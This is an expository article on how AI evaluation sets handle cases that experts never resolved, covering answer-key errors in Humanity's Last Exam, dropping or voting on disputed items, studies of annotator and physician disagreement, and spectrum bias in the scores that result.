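# Building evaluation sets from cases that experts never resolved

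## What is an unresolved case, and how do evaluation sets usually treat it?

An unresolved case is one on which qualified experts still disagree, or decline to decide, after a specified investigation. Radiologists meet such cases in scans, forensic examiners in damaged fingerprints, and online moderators in posts that one reader finds hateful and another merely rude. These cases matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers mostly measure an AI system by comparing its answers with answers people have recorded as correct. If the experts never reached an answer, researchers have no obvious answer to record and must decide whether to include the case at all. They face this decision with evaluation sets, which they use to measure how well a system performs, and with oversight data, the human judgments used to train and supervise AI systems.

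### From items to a score

A labelled test set is built from items, such as exam questions, photographs with questions about them, or patients' files. The makers of the set give each item to one or more judges, who may be subject specialists or paid crowd workers. If the judges disagree, the makers use adjudication, such as discussion or a senior reviewer's ruling, to arrive at one label. The dataset then includes this as the reference label, also called the gold label or the answer key. To test an AI system, researchers give it the same items and count how often its answers match the labels. A system that matches 150 of 200 labels has an accuracy of 75%.

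This arithmetic treats the reference label as the ground truth, but the label can differ from the ground truth, which is the fact or standard that makes an answer right whether or not anyone knows it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which now has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. One of its computer science questions concerns a technique in which a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share the target accepts if both are the same model. The original key gave a figure below 1, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small numerical differences between the two runs. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of the whole benchmark, changed the answer to exactly 1, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are equal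 by assumption. This correction changed the reference label to match the ground truth, which had always been 1.

A question can also have a reference label even when experts cannot agree on the answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) describes six multiple-choice questions on which the AI model disagreed with the official answer and still disagreed after a second look. Three experts reviewed these questions, unanimously supported the official answer on three, and could not agree on a correct answer to the other three. A score based on the official key counts all six the same way.

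### Why experts fail to agree

Sometimes a case has a correct answer, but the surviving evidence is too thin to show it. A smudged print on a door handle came from one particular finger, but it may have too few ridges left for examiners to tell whose finger it was, no matter how many of them are asked.

In other cases the experts have plenty of evidence but apply different criteria to it. Two pathologists may count the same number of abnormal cells on the same slide and still disagree about whether the growth is malignant, because they were trained to use different thresholds. The dispute would end if both adopted one threshold, but someone would first have to justify the choice.

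In a third kind of case, experts disagree because their values differ. Two moderators can agree on what a joke about a religious group says, who posted it and who read it, but disagree about whether to remove it because one gives more weight to the insult and the other to free expression. Learning more about the joke might not change either moderator's mind.

Finally, there are unsolved questions, which nobody has answered yet but whose right answers people could recognise. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes that nobody has found. Experts have no answer to record today, but anyone can check a proposed pair of primes by multiplying them.

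Real cases often combine these difficulties. An inquiry into a hospital death may lack part of the medical record and also face competing standards of careful treatment. The difficulties are still worth telling apart, because the question of who left a smudged fingerprint has one right answer that nobody can recover, while a dispute over values may leave several answers that a reasonable judge could defend.

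A labelling error differs from an unresolved case in that a competent check would settle it. The label is wrong because nobody checked or somebody made a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which reviewers found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers also dropped 11 questions while labelling a group of 90. Some of these were self-contradictory, and three described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine a unique answer. An underspecified question can split a panel as a hard case does, but its writer could fix it by supplying the missing rule.

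Zhai and colleagues found that errors and real uncertainty were concentrated in different subjects among the 1,832 questions in Humanity's Last Exam that failed their first check. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, between 36% and 39% of the reference answers were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the checkers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. Part of that difference may reflect which specialists the team had available. The definite errors had a large effect on scores. On questions whose wording or answer the team corrected, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%.

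### Unresolved as of when, and by whom

Calling a case "unresolved" means little without giving the date, the panel and the amount of work done. For example, estimates of flawed or disputed answers in similar subsets of Humanity's Last Exam vary with the review procedure. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer flags a question. Their figure for the whole benchmark was 15.4%.

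These numbers measure slightly different things on slightly different sets of questions, so none of them is the "true" share of disputed items. The increase from 18% to 25% is the most informative difference, since only the counting rule changed. The time reviewers spent also matters. Reviewers for the original benchmark had at most five minutes per question, and disagreement after five minutes is weak evidence that specialists would still disagree after a week of research. Whether further investigation tends to settle such disputes is an empirical question whose answer differs by field.

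A new laboratory method, or a specialist the first panel lacked, can settle an unresolved case without any change in the case itself. A useful record of an unresolved case therefore states who examined what material, when, and for how long.

### An invented example: 100 case files

Suppose the makers of a test set collect 100 case files, each ending in a yes-or-no question. Ten experts judge every file separately, then meet for a joint review, where they explain their reasons and may change their answers. By the end of the review, all ten accept the same answer on 70 files but are still split six to four on the other 30.

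An AI system then answers the same questions. If the panel's agreed answers are correct, the system gets 63 of the 70 settled cases right, an accuracy of 90%. For the other 30, the makers have the experts' votes but no agreed answers to compare with the system's. The six-to-four split does not show why the experts disagreed. Some of the 30 files may lack a crucial document, while others may depend on a standard that the profession has never fixed. The split also does not show that the six are right, or that each expert in the majority was more confident than each expert in the minority.

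### Dropping the item, taking a vote, asking a senior expert

The simplest approach is to drop the 30 files and publish a test of 70. GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, takes this approach in its best-known subset, "Diamond". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full benchmark, non-experts averaged 34% despite having more than half an hour of web access per question. Experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field averaged 65%, or 74% excluding errors identified in retrospect.

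A validator's answer counts as correct only if it matches the key, so the rule removes a question whenever either of the two validators disagrees with the key. The rule does not distinguish between a validator's mistake, a question writer's mistake and a real disagreement among specialists. Not all of the 250 excluded questions were disputed, because the rule also removes questions that non-experts found easy. In the remaining set, an answer that differs from the key is very probably wrong. The set was a standard test for years, until Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, removed it from its main index in September 2026 because the leading models had saturated it.

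Humanity's Last Exam filtered questions mostly at submission. Phan and colleagues asked for questions with unambiguous answers that other experts would accept, and they ruled out anything that depended on subjective interpretation. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors sent in more than 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 were hard enough for the AI models of the time that they went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored and shortlisted these, and each one was approved or rejected in a second round with the organisers. After publication, the organisers paid outsiders to report errors and removed those that proved real. They also ran an audit in which flagged questions went back and forth "until consensus". Contributors had good reason not to submit questions they knew were disputed in their field, so many unresolved cases will have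 been left out before anyone could count them.

The makers can instead keep all 100 files and record the answer that six of the ten experts gave. Voting is common where many crowd workers label each item. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) says that people in language research produce a gold label either by reconciling the differing answers by hand or by aggregating them and keeping the most likely or most widely shared one. Voting is also used for grading. In MLCR-AA, a set of 60 science questions with open answers, three AI judges decide by majority whether a response is complete and free of claims that contradict the record, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This vote determines the grade rather than the answer key, but it also discards how divided the judges were, since a 2–1 vote counts the same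 as a 3–0 vote. For its test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, the firm uses the share of the three judges who passed a response, so the score reflects any split among them.

A third option is to let a senior expert rule. Zhai and colleagues did this for the flawed questions that they thought they could repair. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to each question, its worked solution and its answer. AI models supplied further proposals and checked for consistency. The project's own experts then chose one version or combined several, and 1,143 questions entered the revised benchmark this way. The team restricted the procedure to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it judged that others could reproduce a verdict. Its experts could also declare a question undecidable, which many adjudicators cannot do. If a chief reviewer had to rule on all 30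 split files in the invented example, the dataset would contain 100 labels that looked the same, even though 70 had the support of ten experts and 30 had the support of only the chief reviewer and part of a divided panel.

The same project kept the questions its experts could not decide and released them as a separate "uncertain" set of 689, more than a quarter of the benchmark. Each question has a note on the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. The reasons for placing a question in the set include unresolved expert disagreement and a need for unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference, or knowledge the team did not have. A question's inclusion therefore does not show that the relevant specialists disagree about it.

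### The argument for keeping disagreement

Researchers on human language argued over these habits well before current benchmarks appeared. In a position paper, Basile and colleagues argued against using a single gold label because many tasks have more than one correct answer. Even when only one answer is correct, they argued, annotators disagree so often that it is difficult to choose the gold answer. They traced disagreement to differences between annotators, ambiguity in the item, and the moment of judging, since a lapse of attention may lead the same person to answer differently on another day. Such lapses are labelling errors, and asking again would remove many of them, but disagreement from the other two sources would often remain.

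In 2009, Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman proposed evaluating systems only on "easy" items, those with high agreement. This was reasonable, because a system's mistake on such an item is clearly a mistake. Basile and colleagues replied that the restriction throws away information, hides what the task is really like, and is unnecessary because methods for scoring against differing judgments already existed. They pointed to a 2021 competition on five language and image datasets with several human labels per item. The organisers scored each model both against a single label and against the spread of human answers. Models that took disagreement into account did best on the second measure in nearly all cases.

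That result is weaker support than it may seem. A model that learns from the spread of human answers should predict that spread better, and the competition could not show that the spread was the right target. The judges were also mostly crowd workers labelling short texts and pictures, which is quite different from ten specialists studying and discussing a file. The paper's more durable point is that a score covers only the kind of case it was measured on. If a system is 90% accurate on 70 settled files, that gives no direct evidence about its performance on the 30 unsettled ones.

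*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It concluded that the field still largely treats disagreement as noise, which it removes by majority vote or with statistical models that infer one hidden true label. Much of the review's material concerns socially contested judgments, such as what counts as toxic speech, so the finding may not apply to chemistry exams.

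The main science benchmarks nevertheless rarely keep unresolved questions visible. HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version of Humanity's Last Exam, had by September 2026 gone through a year of internal checks and corrections from outside experts. Scale Labs presents it as a successor for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which faults in the questions and answer key obscure further progress. The makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, they built it by cleaning the original questions with input from research communities, and a grading model marks each response right or wrong against one reference answer. That format has no category for questions on which those communities remain divided. Artificial Analysis likewise updated ambiguous or mistaken questions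 when it revised AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge. HLE-Verified does keep such questions visible in its uncertain set, but as a list of work for later reviewers, with no rule for scoring an AI system's answers to them.

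## Would more investigation have settled the disagreement?

Further investigation might settle some of the 30 split files in the invented example and leave others as divided as before. To find out which files it would settle, researchers ask the same judges again, ask more judges, give the judges more information, or let them argue, and then check whether the disagreement shrinks. Each method removes some kinds of disagreement but not others.

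### Asking again, and asking more people

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from survey research that shows why one round of votes is not enough. It writes a recorded label as Y = μ + β + ρ + σ, where μ is the item's true label, β is the error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ is the judge's lasting tendency, and σ is whatever affected the judge on that occasion, such as tiredness. If each judge answers only once, nobody can tell ρ from σ. A second answer from the same judge begins to separate them. Because μ and β both belong to the item, votes alone can never separate the right answer from a mistake that everyone makes. For tasks such as labelling hate speech, the paper also lets the true label differ from judge to judge.

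Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected annotations for the *VariErr NLI* dataset in two rounds. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

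One pair of sentences concerns the price of newspaper preprints. In the first, the price is perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and in the second it can be as much as $5. The annotators had chosen all three labels, "true", "false" and "open". On the second reading, the annotators who had chosen "true" and "false" each rejected their own reasons. That left "open", since the first sentence gives a lowest price but no highest one. Two other annotators still accepted the reason for "false", though its author had rejected it.

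Errors of this kind turned up in 188 of the 500 items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once they removed the labels that annotators had disowned. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators approved, but the method itself produces part of that increase, because deleting the labels colleagues reject leaves the ones they share. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, although it reflects changes of mind as well as corrected slips, because the annotators had read one another's reasons by then. After the annotators withdrew their errors, the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, down from about 1.8. These rates would be lower in ordinary data, because the researchers drew their items from a collection chosen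 because annotators had already disagreed about them.

More judges can show whether a split is stable. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers judge each of about 500 sentence pairs, rating whether the second sentence was true given the first on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people were making random errors around one true answer, the ratings for a pair would form a single hump, and further ratings would only sharpen it. To test this, they fitted one bell curve to each pair's ratings, then a mixture of several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, a single hump predicted them as well. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second hump, and including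 the extra humps generally improved the predictions. One of these splits depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Hiring another 50 workers from the same pool would probably reproduce the split for such a pair, but defining "swat" might end it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light because they wanted to know how people read sentences without guidance. Their result is therefore evidence about the effect of more votes, but little evidence about the effect of clearer rules.

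They also tested whether more context helps, using a new set of sentences from Wikipedia. Raters saw two single words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. Disagreement increased with context, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not imply "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought the question was open. The researchers called this study exploratory, since longer texts also tire people. But tired raters should scatter at random, and the ratings also showed a greater tendency to form separate humps for sentences than for words, though this tendency did not grow further for paragraphs.

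### Letting the judges talk

In a discussion, a judge may learn of a fact or an argument that they would never have found by rereading the case. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion resolves a disagreement. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The researchers picked 40 short reviews that had each split five earlier judges three to two. The other task was to extract a fact by deciding whether a sentence stated that a certain person lived, or died, in a certain place. Workers had a written definition for this task, and 25 of the 40 sentences had known answers.

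Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. The software then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two about a text. The members discussed the text under pseudonyms in two rounds of online chat. Afterwards each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and ticked the reasons for the disagreement from a list. The researchers counted a case as resolved only if every remaining member chose the same one of the two labels. They excluded groups that had lost too many members or had lost the dissenter, which left 308 of 418 groups. Of these, 206 still had all three members, and 102 had lost one, leaving one member on each side.

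The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of resolution while the others stay fixed. The table shows their coefficients converted to multipliers, so 0.5 means half the odds.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All members, rather than none, called the case subjective | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| All, rather than none, blamed contradictory evidence | −1.48 | 0.23 |
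| All, rather than none, blamed a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| Members wrote equal amounts, rather than one writing almost everything | −1.49 | 0.23 |
| Two against one, rather than one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sarcasm task, rather than fact task (not statistically significant) | +0.61 | 1.84 |

If a group has a 75% chance of agreeing when no member calls the case subjective, the model's estimate falls to about 26% when every member does. Failure to agree may partly explain why members called a case subjective, because workers ticked their reasons after the discussion, and members of a group that was making no progress had grounds to conclude that the matter was one of taste. Once the model accounted for the reasons workers gave, groups were no less likely to settle a sarcasm case than a factual one. So it would be a mistake to label a whole task "subjective" and assume that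 its disputes will last.

Groups whose members wrote similar amounts resolved fewer cases than groups in which one person did most of the writing, which surprised the researchers. One explanation is that a persistent member sometimes kept typing until the others gave in. A dataset would then record a case as resolved when some members had only stopped arguing. Money may have added to the pressure to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered 50 cents for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the correct expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". Only unanimous groups could earn this bonus. Few cases had an expert answer, so in the end they paid every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

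The accuracy results do not fit this explanation well. Among resolved cases with known answers, groups with equal participation were also less likely to have agreed on the correct one. The talkative members were therefore right more often than the surrender theory would suggest, at least about where people had lived or died. Perhaps the member who had read the definition most closely had the most to explain, or perhaps a long, balanced exchange is a sign of a difficult sentence. Nobody can run the same check on the sarcastic reviews or on an expert panel's unresolved cases, because neither has an answer key. The reasons that workers ticked gave a better warning of false consensus. Groups that agreed were more likely to be wrong when members had thought that someone with more expertise might see something they had missed.

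Discussion improved individual answers overall. Workers who had talked scored higher on the 25 sentences with known answers than workers labelling for the first time. They also scored higher than 24 workers who reconsidered alone and 26 who reconsidered after seeing how others had voted. Neither of these smaller groups improved detectably. The comparison left out answers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest judgments from the discussion group's score.

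The researchers also reported that groups split two to one ended with the original majority's answer about half the time, and they took this as a sign that members did not simply follow the majority. The other half includes groups that stayed deadlocked as well as groups that the dissenter won over, so the result does not mean that the dissenter prevailed half the time.

These workers were not specialists and had no professional reputation to defend. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, ran a similar procedure with 36 sleep technologists, whose job includes reading overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. Panels of three classified each 30-second window of a recording into one of five sleep stages. They disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). The experts then took turns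 reviewing the disputed windows, citing a rule from the professional guidelines for each decision. After three rounds, 1,667 of the disputed windows (37%) remained unresolved.

More than six in ten disputes between trained people therefore ended after modest further work. The remaining 37% may include disputes that could have been settled, because each expert had only one turn and the first to review a window never answered the two who followed. In earlier trial meetings, the researchers had seen discussions tilt towards the most dominant experts and those whom colleagues thought most expert, so they hid identities in the main study. They also saw some disputes end without argument as soon as someone adjusted how the signals appeared on the screen.

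### Missing information, or different standards

Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about why medical experts disagree when they assess AI systems. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement to missing information, which someone could supply. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to conflicting clinical philosophies, which discussion should not be expected to resolve.

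HealthBench tests AI answers to health questions and includes physicians' judgments of those answers. In each case, a physician reads a conversation and an AI response and decides whether the response meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts, from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variation in the verdicts. They attributed 2.4% to general differences in strictness between physicians, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the case. The 81.8% includes differences between good and bad responses, which physicians may agree about. It also includes any tendency of a physician to be strict about one sort of case and lenient about another, and any inconsistency from day to day. It therefore isn't the share of disagreement that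 hard cases produce. When the researchers modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Medical specialty, the wording of the response and the dataset's own topic labels explained little or none of it.

For 8,526 cases, physicians other than the graders recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation involved. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no recorded uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, which no further question to the patient would remove. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for cases without uncertainty. This suggests that test makers could prevent some disputes by writing fuller scenarios. But nobody has yet filled the gaps and asked the physicians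 to grade again, and the uncertainty tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The finding about medical ambiguity is also limited because the physicians were grading an AI response against a criterion and did not have to settle the medical question themselves. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response describes the uncertainty well. There is also little data on each case. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every dispute was one against one, and no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a pathology study in which doctors who read the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypical cells. If HealthBench's graders were nearly as inconsistent, a second look would remove many of the splits or replace them with new ones.

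Jafari and colleagues studied far fewer experts in more depth. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented mental health messages. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing behaviour linked to attention deficit disorder.

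The lowest value was for "boundaries", or whether a response makes an AI system's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2. Of 170 responses that another psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

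Jafari and colleagues conclude from these differences that adjudication could not have resolved the disagreement. The experts had already had a calibration session, and more discussion might have taught them to conform. Their ratings followed from coherent views of good care, so agreement would have required someone to give up a professional philosophy. Adjudication also assumes that a correct answer exists. Jafari and colleagues warn that when none does, adjudication risks "false consensus", a single label that hides a legitimate difference.

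The warning is sound, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Nobody asked the three psychiatrists to discuss the disputed responses after rating them, so the prediction that adjudication would fail is untested. Part of the dispute over boundaries would also be easy to remove. All three could presumably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, even though they disagree about whether it should, and a test maker could record those as two separate items. Low reliability figures can also exaggerate a dispute, because the intraclass correlation falls when the rated items differ little from one another. Even for the responses about suicide, the ratings deviated by an average of 0.6 of a point. The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy and no repeated ratings, so it is hard to separate the influence of a school of thought from one person's habits. Jafari and colleagues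 call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. HealthBench's 2.4% reflects only how strict or lenient each physician is overall, so a clash of philosophies that appears only in some cases would be hidden in the remainder. The psychiatrists in the other study described a shortage of information. One said that the same response might help one patient and harm another, and that each rater had to imagine who was reading it. If two experts picture different patients, a paragraph about the patient could lead them to agree, as the HealthBench result suggests, but it would not resolve differing views about how an AI system should present itself.

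### Matching the work to the cause

If context resolves one kind of disagreement and discussion another, there is no need to apply both to every case. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) present a procedure for choosing between them. Each rater marks a range of acceptable values on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means that the rater finds the item ambiguous, so the item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. Ranges in different places on the scale mean that the raters disagree. Because wide ranges often overlap by chance, the disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance for ranges of that width, minus the actual overlap between raters.

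If two raters use a scale from 0 to 1, and one accepts 0.2 to 0.4 while the other accepts 0.6 to 0.8, the ambiguity score is only 0.2. Their ranges do not overlap, where chance would give an overlap of 0.2, so the disagreement score is +0.2: both raters are fairly sure, and they conflict. If both instead accept everything from 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is −0.4, because they share the same uncertainty. On a form that asks for one number, the second pair might also have written 0.3 and 0.7 and appeared to disagree.

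Chen and Zhang tested two ways to improve ratings with crowd workers, who rated how related two words are and how toxic an online comment is. They added context to items with high ambiguity. For items with high disagreement, a small group discussed them and wrote a guideline for future raters. Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments among the most ambiguous tenth of items. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments among the most disputed tenth.

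Each task had only 50 items, so those percentages describe five items apiece. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, even without treatment. The comparison between treatments partly guards against this, since the treatment aimed at the other problem produced no significant reduction on the same items. Adding context to every item slightly increased average disagreement on both tasks, though not significantly, much as extra text had done for Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. When Chen and Zhang simulated the complete procedure, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average across all items, but again not significantly.

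One of the guidelines told raters that "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Such a rule can make raters agree without anyone having shown that it is the right rule. They disagree less because they are now judging whether a statement is toxic under the rule, rather than whether it is toxic. That may be all that matters to a company that needs consistent moderation, but a test maker who records the result as ground truth would be treating a policy decision as a fact about which statements are toxic.

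### What would justify the label "unresolved"

Suppose that one of the 30 split files in the invented example concerns whether a nurse's delay in calling a doctor fell below an acceptable standard. Six experts think it did and four think it did not. This split is weak evidence of how the whole profession would divide. If three-quarters of all qualified experts thought the delay unacceptable, a random panel of ten would divide six to four in that direction about 15% of the time. A second panel that had not heard the first one's arguments would show whether the division lasts.

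The makers would also need to check that the individual answers are stable. They could ask the original ten experts again in private some weeks later and have them judge their earlier reasons, as the VariErr annotators did. If three of the six no longer accept what they wrote, the file contained errors that looked like a dispute. The same check would be useful for the 70 settled files, because experts who gave way to a forceful colleague in the joint review may return to their first opinion when asked alone.

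If several experts say that their answer depends on when the patient's blood pressure dropped, someone has to look for the chart and see whether it settles the disagreement. If it does, the experts disagreed because the file was incomplete. If the hospital destroyed the chart, the evaluation set's makers have a specific reason to think that further searching will not help, which is better evidence than the experts' general impression that the case is hard.

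The makers can find out whether the experts are applying different standards by asking all ten to answer under each standard. All ten may agree that the delay was unacceptable if nurses must call within 15 minutes, and acceptable if they may use their judgment for up to an hour. In that case, the facts are settled and the dispute is about which standard should apply. Discussion may still change someone's mind, so the experts should have the chance to debate the standard anonymously, with a private final vote and no reward for agreeing.

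If the experts still disagree after all this, the makers of the evaluation set can fairly call the case unresolved, meaning that these experts did not settle it with this material. To call it irresolvable, they would need a reason why no later evidence or argument could settle it. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough, or gave its judges enough new material, to provide such a reason.

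## What goes wrong when unresolved cases are dropped, and when they are kept?

The makers of the invented test set have 30 files that ten experts examined, discussed and failed to settle. They can publish a score that leaves these files out or find a way to count them, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two candidates.

### Dropping the split files

If the makers drop the 30 unresolved files, they publish a score of 90%, because the AI system got 63 of the 70 settled files right. Many readers will take this as its accuracy on case files in general, which would be right only if the system did equally well on the other 30.

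The results do limit what the accuracy on all 100 files could be, provided that each file has a true answer and the panel's agreed answers are correct. The system would have 63 right if it got every split file wrong and 93 if it got them all right, so its accuracy lies between 63% and 93%. In general, if a share *u* of the files is unresolved and the system has accuracy *a* on the rest, the limits are (1 − *u*)*a* and (1 − *u*)*a* + *u*. These are always *u* apart, so the only way to bring them closer is to settle some of the split files. A better system, or a larger test with the same share of split files, would leave the gap unchanged.

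The experts' votes narrow the range only with a further assumption. Suppose each six-person majority had a 60% chance of being right, whatever the system answered. The system's expected number of correct answers on the split files would then be between 12 and 18, for a total of 75% to 81%. But the votes alone cannot justify that assumption, because all ten experts may lack the same document. And if a file has no true answer, the limits do not apply to it.

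A comparison can still show which of two systems is better when each score has a range of 30 points. Suppose a second system gets 58 of the 70 settled files right, so its range is 58% to 88% and overlaps the first system's. If the two systems give the same answer on 27 of the split files, they can differ on only three. The first system is then ahead by at least two files, whatever the correct answers to the split files are. The makers can work this out only if they run both systems on the split files, which they cannot grade.

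### Why the remaining files are easier

The makers removed files because experts could not agree on them, so the 70 that remain are not a random sample. Thin evidence or a borderline finding that divides experts will often mislead an AI system as well. Suppose new evidence later settled all 30 removed files and showed that the system had got 18 right. Its accuracy on the whole set would be 81%. If a hospital used the system mainly for difficult files, and seven in ten resembled the removed ones, its accuracy there would be 69%. The forensic dispute over error rates is similarly about which answers to count.

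Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests introduced with optimism had later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of studies and found that a test can receive "falsely high values" if researchers try it on too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. A test can also look better than it is, they found, if researchers do not keep its interpretation separate from the diagnosis they use to grade it. The invented panel would have this second problem if it saw the AI system's answers before its joint review.

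Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how the first problem arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Doctors define many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Because every measurement has some error, people close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many of them are in the study. In one simulation, 20% of people had the disease and everyone's values formed a single hump. The test detected 85% of those with the disease and cleared 95% of those without it. When the sick and the healthy instead formed two well-separated groups, with 20% still sick, these figures rose to 98% and 99%.

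In their worked example, researchers evaluate an imaginary test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 other patients from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of the infections and clears 97% of the uninfected. In a second study, of a general population where 10% of people are infected, the figures are 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have the same 10% infection rate would conclude from the first study that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. Using the second study, the doctor would put the chance at 50%.

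Evidence from real tests is more mixed. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between disease prevalence and test performance. The share of healthy people that a test cleared fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Prevalence is only a rough guide to the number of borderline patients, so these figures don't measure the effect of dropping disputed cases. Begg and McNeil (1988), who come closer to the test makers' situation, list the omission of uninterpretable results among the sources of bias in studies of radiologic tests, along with the lack of a definitive test to compare against.

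Excluding cases can also make the remaining set harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases whose photographs all three dermatologists had judged good enough to assess. The researchers kept only the 78 for which they could reconstruct three separate lists of diagnoses from the published labels. These 78 had more diagnoses per case, lower confidence and weaker consensus than the 240 they excluded. The earlier photograph requirement may have had the opposite effect, by removing some of the hardest cases. Readers can't tell from the exclusion rules alone whether the final set is harder or easier, so test makers need to compare the excluded cases with the rest, as these researchers did.

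### Recording the majority answer as correct

Suppose the makers keep all 100 files and record the answer of the six as correct wherever the panel split. An AI system that gets the same 63 settled files right and always gives the majority answer on the 30 split files scores 93%. A human expert who is right on all 70 settled files and sides with the majority on 60% of the split files, as the panel's own members do on average, can expect to score 88% (70 + 18) and would reach 93% only about one time in 25.

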